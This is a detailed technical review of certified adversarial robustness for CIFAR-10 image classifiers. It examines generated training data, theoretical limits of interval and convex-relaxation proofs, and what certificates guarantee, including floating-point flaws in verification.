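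Across all the networks, a larger reduction in the gap went with a larger gain in certified accuracy, and the slope was similar for every architecture except the distance network. Altstidl and colleagues suggest using this relationship to predict gains. It is less useful for predicting the best achievable accuracy, because a network that overfits badly has a large gap to close but also starts with low certified accuracy.

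For SortNet, most of the improvement comes from larger margins, not from more correct answers. In the 6,000-epoch runs, clean accuracy stayed almost unchanged, at 54.81 per cent before and 54.75 after, while certified accuracy rose by more than five points. Altstidl and colleagues also followed each test image from the best network trained on real images to the best one trained with generated images:

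- 1,054 images became both correct and certified. The first network had already classified 691 of them correctly, but with too small a margin.
- 596 images stopped being both correct and certified. The second network still classified 337 of them correctly.

The net gain is 458 images, of which 354 come from changes in margin alone. These counts correspond to certified accuracies of 36.96 and 41.54 per cent, slightly different from any in the table, perhaps because the counts come from a different epoch. The certified radii also grew for images that SortNet classified wrongly, so the extra data made its predictions more stable in general.

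Altstidl and colleagues contrast SortNet with LOT, an architecture for the L2 norm. LOT's clean accuracy rose by almost five points while its certified radii hardly changed, so they attribute its gain to better classification. But their counts for LOT are similar to those for SortNet. LOT gained 452 correct and certified images, 352 of them through changes in margin alone. Unlike SortNet, it also learned to classify several hundred new images correctly, though without enough margin to certify them.

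In both networks, many images have certified radii far larger than 8/255. The excess doesn't raise certified accuracy at that radius, so Altstidl and colleagues recommend training with lower robustness targets for images that are already safe.

### Saturation near one million images

Using more than one million generated images brought almost no further benefit. In the table above, using 5 or 10 million images improves on the result with one million by at most 0.20 points, and in three of the six columns one million is best. The gains do not rise steadily with the number of images, although Brau and colleagues describe them that way. For SortNet with dropout and 3,000 epochs, certified accuracy falls from 41.23 per cent to 40.35 and then rises to 41.32 as the number of images increases.

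In an earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) interpret the same runs differently, calling one million images "not optimal in most scenarios". That is literally true, since one million was best in only 6 of the 27 combinations of network, size and training time that they tested across both norms. But the largest shortfall was 0.43 points, less than a change of random seed can cause, so the later description of the differences as mostly negligible is the better summary.

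Adversarial training keeps improving up to much larger amounts of generated data. Altstidl and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gowal and others in which increasing the number of generated images from one million to 100 million raised accuracy under attack by 2.65 points for one network and 2.52 for a larger one. The current leader used 300 million. Further progress, however, requires far more computation. Brau and colleagues report that the leader's training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and that a trend fitted to such networks levels off at about 90 per cent accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

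Altstidl and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the difference. The 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs form a Glivenko–Cantelli class, which means that as a random sample grows, the average loss on it approaches the average loss on the whole population for all functions in the class at once. A 1-Lipschitz network's training loss must therefore approach its test loss as the training set grows, and once the two are close, more data of the same kind helps little. Adversarial training puts no fixed limit on how fast the network's outputs can change and restrains the network mainly around the training images, so it may need many more of them.

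The paper does not test this hypothesis, and the theorem behind it is too weak to explain saturation at one million generated images. The theorem guarantees that the two losses eventually converge but not how soon, and for arbitrary 1-Lipschitz functions of 3,072 inputs the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. It also assumes that the training and test images come from the same distribution. Generated images come from the diffusion model's approximation of that distribution, and drawing more of them cannot correct the model's errors.

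The networks may also be too small to use more data. Altstidl and colleagues found that gains leveled off near one million generated images at every network size they tried, but they varied size only for the L2 architectures, and for LOT only from 10 to 40 layers. They judged that larger L-infinity networks would take too much computation, which grows with the square of the width in fully connected layers. It is therefore still unknown whether a much larger SortNet would benefit from 10 million images.

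### Real data, better images and larger networks in the L2 norm

Experiments in the L2 norm suggest that generated images help much less than real ones. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the number of real images added about five points of certified accuracy at L2 radius 36/255. At that rate, adding a million real images to the original 50,000, or about 4.4 doublings, would add about 22 points. The largest gain that Altstidl and colleagues measured from generated images at the same radius was 5.03 points.

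The 22 points are probably too optimistic, because the curve must flatten as it approaches 100 per cent. Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million generated images and found the gains for 1-Lipschitz networks eventually shrank unless the networks grew too. They suggest the lower quality of generated images may be partly responsible. Their estimate for randomized smoothing, which places no limit on the underlying network, kept improving with more data.

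*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the quality of generated images matters. It compared an older diffusion model with the type that Altstidl and colleagues used, and tried removing the 20% of images that a separate classifier found least typical of their intended class. The table gives certified accuracy at L2 radius 36/255 for one 1-Lipschitz architecture.

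| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Half generated, older model, unfiltered | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Half generated, older model, filtered | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| Half generated, newer model, unfiltered | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Half generated, newer model, filtered | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| Three quarters generated, newer model, filtered | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only, newer model, filtered | 75.4 | 47.6 |

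On CIFAR-10, the better generator and the filter together added 0.9 points, while raising the share of generated images from half to three quarters added 1.6. The filtered results do not strictly come from CIFAR-10 data alone, because the filter's classifier was pretrained on 940 million other photographs. However, the filter contributes less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

Training only on generated images beat training only on real ones by more than six points. Altstidl and colleagues saw the same for the distance network at 8/255 and for a small LOT network. But they report that in adversarial training, accuracy falls clearly once more than about 70 per cent of the images are generated.

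Hu and colleagues explain the benefit differently from Altstidl and colleagues. They found that networks learn generated images faster, which suggests that these images are easier to classify on average. In their view, a 1-Lipschitz network wastes much of its limited capacity on memorising unusual or ambiguous photographs. Adding easy images reduces the share of such cases and leaves more capacity for wide margins elsewhere. This explanation implies that the networks underfit their training data, whereas the generalisation gap suggests that they overfit it. The gap of almost 13 points for SortNet without dropout is direct evidence of overfitting, but the architecture that Hu and colleagues used may not overfit.

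More recent work suggests that the effects of data and network size interact. When Hu and colleagues scaled up LipNeXt in 2026, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall, so they added generated images. With those images, a network twice as large had higher certified accuracy at all three of the usual L2 radii.

### The failed test with interval training

Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated images with MTL-IBP, which averages an interval loss and an attack loss, but accuracy collapsed. The table gives clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 with equal weights on the two losses. An asterisk marks runs where they stopped verification after 24 hours, so those figures cover only the test images the verifier had finished.

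| Generated images | 260 epochs | 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69 / 35.08 | 54.68 / 35.95 |
| 50,000 | 55.46 / 34.14 | 55.64 / 34.74 |
| 100,000 | 57.70 / 32.04 | 55.88 / 34.57 |
| 200,000 | 66.04 / 21.07* | 57.34 / 33.05 |
| 500,000 | 79.31 / 0.34* | 68.63 / 17.57* |
| 1 million | program error | 79.10 / 0.54* |
| 5 million | 94.60 / 0.00 | 94.60 / 0.00* |
| 10 million | 94.82 / 0.00 | 95.09 / 0.00 |

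In the first row, MTL-IBP without generated images reaches 35.95 per cent, slightly above the 35.84 per cent of AD-CERT, the best result that Melis and colleagues reported for a ReLU network. The MTL-IBP figure comes from a single run, and the difference is well within random variation.

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data. Unfinished verification does not explain the collapse. Verification finished for three of the four runs with 5 or 10 million images, and the zero results often came quickly because a simple attack had already found adversarial examples. But networks with 95 per cent clean accuracy and no robustness look as though they had ordinary training, with the robust part of the loss having hardly any effect.

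Such a network seems unlikely to achieve a low value of the full MTL-IBP loss. A network that gives all ten classes the same score on every image has a cross-entropy of log 10, about 2.30, in both parts of the loss. An ordinary network has very loose interval bounds at 8/255, so its interval loss should be far higher than that. When training at the full radius, the constant network should therefore have the lower total loss, even though it is useless as a classifier.

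The training schedule is one possible explanation. Certified training raises the radius gradually over a set number of epochs. If the program counted those epochs as passes through the enlarged dataset, while the total number of training steps stayed the same, runs with many generated images would have ended before the radius reached 8/255. The results fit this explanation closely. Doubling both the number of generated images and the number of epochs barely changes clean accuracy, which is 57.70 per cent with 100,000 images and 260 epochs, and 57.34 per cent with 200,000 and 520. With 500,000 and one million images, it is 79.31 and 79.10 per cent. The same holds in the runs where the interval loss had a weight of only 0.05.

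This explanation is a conjecture. Altstidl and colleagues do not discuss it, and only inspecting their training code could confirm it. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test, so it remains open whether interval training can benefit from more data. A fair repeat would raise the radius over the same number of training steps regardless of the number of images.

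## Does the limit lie in the task, the networks or the proofs?

Certified accuracy at 8/255 could be low for three reasons. The images may not allow any classifier to be both accurate and robust at this radius. Such classifiers may exist, but the proof methods may be unable to certify them. Finally, there may be accurate networks that these methods can certify, but nobody has managed to train one. The evidence is strongest against the first explanation. Theorems show that proof methods have limits, but none rules out a network with much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That leaves the networks' size, training and data, and existing experiments do not separate the effects of these well.

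### Do the classes overlap?

Some images have no certain label. If four in five photographs that look exactly like a given one show a cat and the rest show a dog, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong a fifth of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

β = average over x of [ 1 − max over k of p(k | x) ],

where p(k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k.

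*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error. A robust classifier has to give every point in an image's box the same label, so each image in effect spreads its label over its box. Where boxes from two classes overlap, the labels conflict and no classifier can satisfy both. Zhang and Sun prove that this spreading never lowers the Bayes error, and they derive an upper limit on any classifier's certified accuracy. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, spreading labels over a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 per cent. The limit on certified accuracy was 85.72 per cent, and a network with certified training reached 84.24 per cent.

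Zhang and Sun put the limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 67.49 per cent. Their abstract doesn't state the radius, but they computed this figure at 2/255, not 8/255, and found that the limit falls as the radius grows. The best certified accuracy at 2/255 is now 65.08 per cent, so if the limit were right, little would be left to gain at that radius.

The limit is probably too low. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, most of the space between images is empty, and the estimated overlap between classes there depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

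The formula can also give too low a limit when the distribution is known, because it in effect requires robustness around images that are already perturbed. Suppose the data consist of two points on a line, at 0 and 2.2ε, with different labels. A threshold halfway between them classifies everything within ε of each point correctly, so certified accuracy can reach 100 per cent. The formula first spreads the points over the intervals from −ε to ε and from 1.2ε to 3.2ε, which do not overlap. It then spreads them again by ε, and the labels now conflict between 0.2ε and 2ε. That region contains 40 per cent of the once-spread data, all of which the formula counts as errors, so it gives a limit of 60 per cent.

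Measured accuracies also suggest that the limit of 67.49 per cent at 2/255 is too low. The best adversarially trained network keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy under the same attacks at 2/255 cannot be lower, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. For the limit to hold, more than 600 of the test images that survived the attacks at 8/255 would need an undiscovered adversarial example within 2/255. This is possible, since better attacks have lowered some published results by several points, but unlikely. Zhang and Sun also estimate that the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 is at least 3.1 per cent. That would cap clean accuracy at 96.9 per cent, yet the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50 per cent.

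### The distance between differently labelled images

In CIFAR-10, the boxes of radius 8/255 around differently labelled images do not overlap. Two such boxes can overlap only if their centres are within 16/255, or about 0.063, of each other in L-infinity distance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.212 between training images with different labels, and 0.220 between a test image and a differently labelled training image. Both are more than three times the maximum distance at which the boxes could overlap.

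Yang and colleagues then prove that such separation allows a perfect robust classifier. Like the distance network that memorises its training set, this classifier picks the class with the image nearest to the input, but it compares the input with every possible image of each class, not only stored ones.

Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some label uncertainty is inevitable. They point out that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But a few dissenting votes are enough to count as disagreement, so this doesn't show that the classes overlap enough to lower accuracy by tens of percentage points.

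A more serious weakness is that constructing the perfect classifier requires every possible image of each class, while a real classifier is trained on only 50,000 images. No training image of the wrong class is closer than 0.220 to a test image, but the nearest training image of the right class may be even further away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. Their result is evidence against the task being the limit, but it doesn't show that the available data are enough to learn a robust classifier.

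### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far adversarial training could go with unlimited computation. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of images. The other letters are constants that the fit determines, and two of them, B and E, also vary with the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E remains. For generated images as good as real ones, this remaining loss corresponds to about 90 per cent accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation needed to reach human performance at about 3,000 years on 25,000 of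 the fastest graphics processors of the time.

That estimate extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude of computation. E also applies only to one kind of adversarial training on one family of networks. Another method might have a lower E, so the plateau is not necessarily a property of the images.

To see whether the task itself might limit accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64 per cent. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four raters recognised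 the original class. In 39 per cent of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

The agreement between the two figures may be partly a coincidence. The raters were few and not independent of the research. Their accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which means they also got between 11 and 15 per cent of the clean versions wrong. Those errors alone would account for three or four of the 9.5 points between their score and a perfect one. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and images designed to fool people might do so more often.

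An altered cat can look like a dog even if no dog in the dataset is near it, so invalid images do not contradict the measured separation. A network that had memorised the cat could still label the image "cat" and be scored as correct, whereas one that had learned what dogs look like would probably label it "dog". The benchmark may therefore penalise some sensible labels. But if 90 per cent is the real ceiling, the task explains only four or five of the 53 points between ordinary clean accuracy and the certified record. The leading network on RobustBench in April 2026, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still more than 16 points below that ceiling.

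### Networks that intervals can certify

If robust classifiers exist, then some networks that compute robust classifiers can be proved robust with interval bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a more general result. Let f be any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, and let δ be any positive error. Then there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box B in that set lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on B. So even if an accurate and robust network has loose interval bounds, another network computes almost the same function and has almost exact interval bounds.

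This is possible because the bounds depend on how a network computes a function, and not only on which function it computes. Baader and colleagues use the example of a function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. Two networks that compute it are

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between −1 and 1, the true outputs lie in [0, 1]. In the first network, the two terms have intervals [0, 2] and [0, 1], so their difference has the interval [−1, 2]. In the second, the inner ReLU and the output both have the interval [0, 1], so the output interval is exact.

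### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that even arbitrarily close bounds are not always close enough. Its dataset has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −, + and −. Boxes around neighbouring points do not touch until the radius reaches 1, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no single ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval arithmetic to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

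The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, illustrates the problem. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it is as robust as possible. On the box from −c to c, each ReLU has the interval [0, c], and the lower bound on the output is 1 − 2c, although the true minimum is 1 − c. Intervals therefore certify the middle point only up to a radius of ½. A different network does better:

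1 − k · ReLU(x − c) − k · ReLU(−x − c).

With c = 0.9 and k = 10, both ReLUs are 0 on the whole box from −0.9 to 0.9, so the interval bounds give exactly 1. On the box from 1.1 to 2.9, the first ReLU is at least 0.2, so the output is at most −1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the box from −2.9 to −1.1. Interval bounds therefore certify all three points at radius 0.9. But k must exceed 1/(2 − 2c), which grows without limit as c approaches 1, so no single network of this form covers every radius below 1.

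Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. At 8/255 it can't be. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images is 0.106, and 8/255 is only 30 per cent of that. At this radius, the same trick certifies every training image. For each training image t, build a unit

ReLU( 1 − k · Σᵢ [ ReLU(xᵢ − tᵢ − ε) + ReLU(tᵢ − xᵢ − ε) ] ),

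and let the score of each class be the sum of the units for its images. On the box around t, every inner ReLU is 0, so the interval bounds for this unit give exactly 1. On the box around an image of another class, at least one inner ReLU is no smaller than 0.212 − 2ε, or about 0.149. With k = 7 the unit is therefore exactly 0. The correct class scores at least 1 and all others score 0, so plain intervals certify 100 per cent of the training images at 8/255. The network needs two hidden layers and about 307 million connections between them, which is large but not absurd. It would be useless on new photographs, because nearly all of them would score 0 for every class.

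Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. If points spaced 2 apart on a line have alternating labels, intervals cannot certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.3, that is 12 points. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust on these points, so the limit comes from the intervals. The result doesn't apply to deeper networks such as CNN7.

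### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether tighter bounds avoid such limits. They studied relaxations that treat one neuron at a time, the tightest of which is the triangle relaxation. It bounds an unstable ReLU with the same upper line as CROWN but uses both of CROWN's possible lower lines, 0 and z, at once. They proved that for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on at least one box.

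The simplest network for the maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Clipping the output at 1 would fix the bound for this range, but if x and y both lie between 0 and ½, the upper bound would still be ¾ instead of ½. This limit applies to ReLU networks with these relaxations. A distance neuron computes a maximum directly, so it needs no relaxation.

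Multi-neuron relaxations, which describe several neurons together, are also inexact for some networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this even for relaxations that enclose the joint outputs of each layer in the tightest possible convex shape. In the paper's example, the first layer can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair (u₁, u₂) that can occur. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large. The same holds for relaxations that cover several layers at once, provided they cover at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the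 network's depth.

Mao and colleagues prove that, for any continuous piecewise linear function and any one input region, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact bounds under a multi-neuron relaxation. The proof clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires knowing them in advance. They contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but that result requires exact bounds on every box at once, which is a harder condition. The two kinds of relaxation do differ for max(x, y), computed as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y are at most 1, a multi-neuron relaxation uses the fact that x − y cannot exceed 1 − y to bound the ReLU by 1 − y and the output by exactly 1.

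These results do not directly limit certified accuracy, because a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, which need not be exact. Looser bounds on the trained network also matter little at 8/255, since complete verifiers leave very few images undecided. If tighter relaxations help at this radius, they will have to do so through training. Baader, Müller and colleagues expect that tighter relaxations would allow better networks if someone solved the optimisation problems described earlier. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave the algorithms to future work.

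### Why existence is not enough

The universal approximation theorem gives no bound on the size of the network. The construction by Baader, Mirman and Vechev divides the input space with a grid fine enough that the function hardly changes between neighbouring points, then builds small bumps on blocks of the grid. A grid with a spacing of 8/255 has about 32 steps for each of the 3,072 pixel values, so it has 32^3,072 cells, a number with more than 4,600 digits. A better construction could need a much smaller network for a particular function, as it does for memorising the training set, but nobody knows how small the network could be for a function that also classifies new photographs well.

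*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can turn every network into one that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact interval bounds. Such a method would make it easy to estimate any network's minimum and maximum output, because one interval pass through the new network would give both. But when the inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below the trivial ½ is harder than any NP-complete problem, under the same assumption. So even someone who already has a robust network has no efficient, general way to make its robustness provable with interval bounds.

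This is a worst-case result, and certified training does not have to convert arbitrary networks. Melis and colleagues attempted such a conversion for one network, using distillation, and lost at most about six points of robust accuracy. That is the most direct measure of how much interval proofs reduce robust accuracy on CNN7, and it is small compared with the whole gap. The loss could be larger on bigger networks, where the teacher would be more robust and might be harder to imitate.

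### Capacity, optimisation or data?

When no proof is required, CNN7's accuracy under attack is about 31 points below that of the leading WideResNet. This gap is due to differences in size, architecture and training data, and it is about as large as the gap between the leading WideResNet's accuracy under attack and the certified record. Any benefit from size does not automatically carry over to interval training, where a Wide-ResNet did no better than CNN7.

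Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws showing that, with good generated images, the size of the network and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. With the same computation as the previous record-holder, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and it was about one point more robust. Experiments on certified training at 8/255 have mostly enlarged either the network or the dataset while keeping the other fixed, so they could have missed a gain that requires enlarging both. Researchers later found such a gain for 1-Lipschitz networks in the L2 norm.

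Widening the L-infinity architectures adds a lot of weights. A fully connected distance network with six layers and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer has about 121 million weights, and doubling the width to 10,240 nearly quadruples that, to about 451 million. The record networks have no convolutional layers, which reuse the same few weights across the whole image. These networks already have as many weights as many of the WideResNets in the scaling study, so they may be limited less by a lack of weights than by using them inefficiently.

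The results with generated images suggest that these networks underfit. When SortNet was trained with a million or more of these images, its clean accuracy was almost the same on training and test images, so it cannot have been much above 55 per cent even on the training images. Adding more images of the same kind cannot correct underfitting, which is consistent with the saturation seen beyond one million. Either the network is too small to fit so many images at this radius, or the optimiser fails to find weights that fit them. The known construction for memorising images needs one first-layer neuron per image, so a network of this width is too narrow for it.

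The best evidence that optimisation matters is that a new loss function alone added almost seven points to the distance network's certified accuracy. No change to the data or the size of an L-infinity network has produced a comparable gain over a well-tuned baseline. The new loss was the first major improvement to the training method, and further improvements are probably possible, but no theorem establishes how much they could add.

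Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find a network that is both accurate and certifiable, either the network lacked capacity or the optimiser was unsuccessful. This leaves out a third possibility, that the training images do not determine a good robust classifier. Prach and Lampert think this is the main difficulty. They believe that robust classifiers that generalise well exist but are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data is crucial. Yang and colleagues likewise found large gaps between training and test accuracy in adversarially trained networks, which dropout reduced in some cases.

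Both findings come from other settings, one from the L2 norm and the other from networks without certificates. A useful experiment for L-infinity certificates at 8/255 would widen a distance network or SortNet in steps, add generated images at each step, and report certified accuracy on both training and test images. The optimiser would be the likely cause if certified accuracy on the training images stayed low at every width, and the data would be the likely cause if it rose but test accuracy did not.

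## What can a user rely on when a model is certified at this level?

A user does not have the true labels needed to compute certified accuracy. For a new photograph, the user sees only the network's answer and whether it is certified. The certificate proves that the answer is the same everywhere in the box around that photograph, but about a third of the record network's certified answers at 8/255 are wrong.

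### Certified but wrong

Altstidl and colleagues sorted the 10,000 test images by whether the network's prediction was correct and whether it was certified. They did this for SortNet at L-infinity radius 8/255 and for LOT, the L2 architecture, at L2 radius 36/255, each trained with and without generated images.

| Network | Certified, right | Certified, wrong | Uncertified, right | Uncertified, wrong | Certified answers that are wrong |
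|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, real images only | 3,696 | 1,267 | 1,933 | 3,104 | 25.5% |
| SortNet, with generated images | 4,154 | 2,073 | 1,322 | 2,451 | 33.3% |
| LOT, real images only | 6,453 | 860 | 1,268 | 1,419 | 11.8% |
| LOT, with generated images | 6,905 | 667 | 1,237 | 1,191 | 8.8% |

SortNet with generated images certifies 6,227 answers, of which 4,154 are correct. The published certified accuracy implies 24 more correct certified answers, too few to affect the proportions.

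A certificate is still some evidence that the answer is correct. SortNet is right on 66.7 per cent of the images it certifies and on 35.0 per cent of the others, because a network tends to have larger margins on images it classifies correctly. But no theorem guarantees that certified answers are more likely to be correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives the same answer with the same confidence for every input. It certifies every image, but on CIFAR-10 it would be right 10 per cent of the time.

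Training on generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy but made its certified answers less likely to be correct. It added 1,264 certified answers, of which only 458 were correct. For LOT, it reduced the share of certified answers that were wrong.

The high share of wrong answers comes from SortNet's low clean accuracy, not from certification itself. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the TAPS network of Mao and colleagues misclassifies 84 of the 10,000 unaltered images and has a certified accuracy of 98.52 per cent. Even if all 84 mistakes were certified, fewer than 1 per cent of its certified answers would be wrong.

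### Answering only with a certificate

A system can use certificates to decide when to abstain. Brau and colleagues describe GloRo, a method that adds an extra class to the network for abstaining. The score of this class is the runner-up's score plus the margin that certification requires, which is 16/255 for a 1-Lipschitz network in the L-infinity norm. The network then abstains exactly when it cannot certify its answer.

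Such a system built on SortNet would answer for 62.3 per cent of unaltered test images, and about two thirds of those answers would be right. If it never abstained, 54.8 per cent of its answers would be right. Abstaining avoids 2,451 wrong answers but also withholds 1,322 right ones.

A certificate is more useful when someone may have altered the image. Suppose an attacker makes an image z from an original x by changing no value by more than 8/255. If the network certifies its answer for z, it gives the same answer for every image whose values are all within 8/255 of z's, including x. The certified answer is therefore the one the network would have given without the attack, so an attacker with this limit can't turn a correct answer into a certified wrong one.

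The attacker can, however, make the system abstain. A change of 8/255 can lower the margin by up to 16/255, so an image is guaranteed to keep its certificate only if its original margin exceeds 32/255, the margin needed for certification at 16/255. The distance network that Zhang and colleagues trained for that radius had a certified accuracy of 29.04 per cent, so it would still give a correct, certified answer at 8/255 for at least that share of images under any permitted attack. An attacker could also increase the margin of an answer that is already wrong until it qualifies for a certificate. The figure of two in three therefore applies to unaltered images, and an attack could lower it.

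Consulting several certified networks would help only a little. Mao and colleagues compared the six interval-based methods in *CTBENCH* at 8/255. On 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, none of the six networks was both correct and certified. If the networks had failed independently, the number would have been about 766. At least one network succeeded on each of the other 4,794 images, but a user without the labels could not always tell which network was right.

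The leading adversarially trained network is right far more often than SortNet. It misclassifies 632 unaltered test images. Even if all 632 were among the 6,227 that SortNet certifies, it would be right on 89.9 per cent of those 6,227, compared with 66.7 per cent for SortNet. Under the attacks tried so far, it is right on 73.71 per cent of all test images, but its output doesn't show which answers an attack could change.

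### What lies outside the box

A certificate at 8/255 covers every combination of pixel-value changes up to that size, but it leaves out some changes that are just as hard to see. If one of the 3,072 values changes by 9/255 and the rest stay the same, the image is outside the certified region. Its L2 distance from the original is only 9/255, far less than the distance to the region's corners. Cullen and colleagues work out the general rule for converting between norms. Under that rule, the certificate gives protection only up to an L2 radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of the usual L2 benchmark of 36/255.

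Everyday changes can also easily take an image outside the certified box. Brightening the whole picture by 4 per cent of the full range is enough, since 8/255 is about 3 per cent. Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph moves the edges of objects, where neighbouring pixels can differ by far more than 8/255. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates based on norms such as L-infinity are unlikely to cover geometric attacks.

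Certified training might still help with such changes, even without a proof. Mao and colleagues compared networks certifiably trained for 2/255 and 8/255 with an ordinarily trained one on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with artificial corruptions. Certified training helped against blur, noise and pixelation, which mostly alter small details. It did worse than ordinary training on changes in brightness and contrast, which affect the whole image. More varied training images might reduce this weakness, but Mao and colleagues expect this could lower certified accuracy. They also found that networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better at handling corruption on a similar set of corrupted MNIST digits.

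These results measure the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. At 8/255, the clean accuracy of the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* is about 60 per cent of an ordinary CNN7's. Even if a corruption did not reduce the MTL-IBP network's accuracy at all, the ordinary network would be just as accurate if it kept about 60 per cent of its own clean accuracy. The tests also cover only interval-trained and adversarially trained networks, so SortNet might respond differently.

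A network's answer for a corrupted or unfamiliar image can also be certified, and the proof is just as valid. For a foggy photograph, it shows that the answer is stable around that foggy photograph. A picture of a bicycle belongs to none of the ten classes, but the network still assigns it to one of them, and that answer may well be certified. The 41.78 per cent is an average over the CIFAR-10 test set, and the share could be very different for other photographs.

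### Proofs for real numbers, networks in floating point

Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point rounding can invalidate a certificate. They searched for images whose distance from a change of class was almost exactly the certified radius, where a tiny error could change the verifier's result, and found adversarial examples that two verifiers had ruled out.

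The problem can be much worse if an attacker supplies the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons to an MNIST classifier to compute sums like the one above. The results depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and they switch a hidden backdoor on or off. One of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another scored 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten on the same graphics card.

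Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 100 images, including MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used for *CTBENCH*. Each missed at least two of the backdoors. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the proof would still apply to a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. Interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding, but that order often varies with the hardware, software and batch size, and sometimes from run to run.

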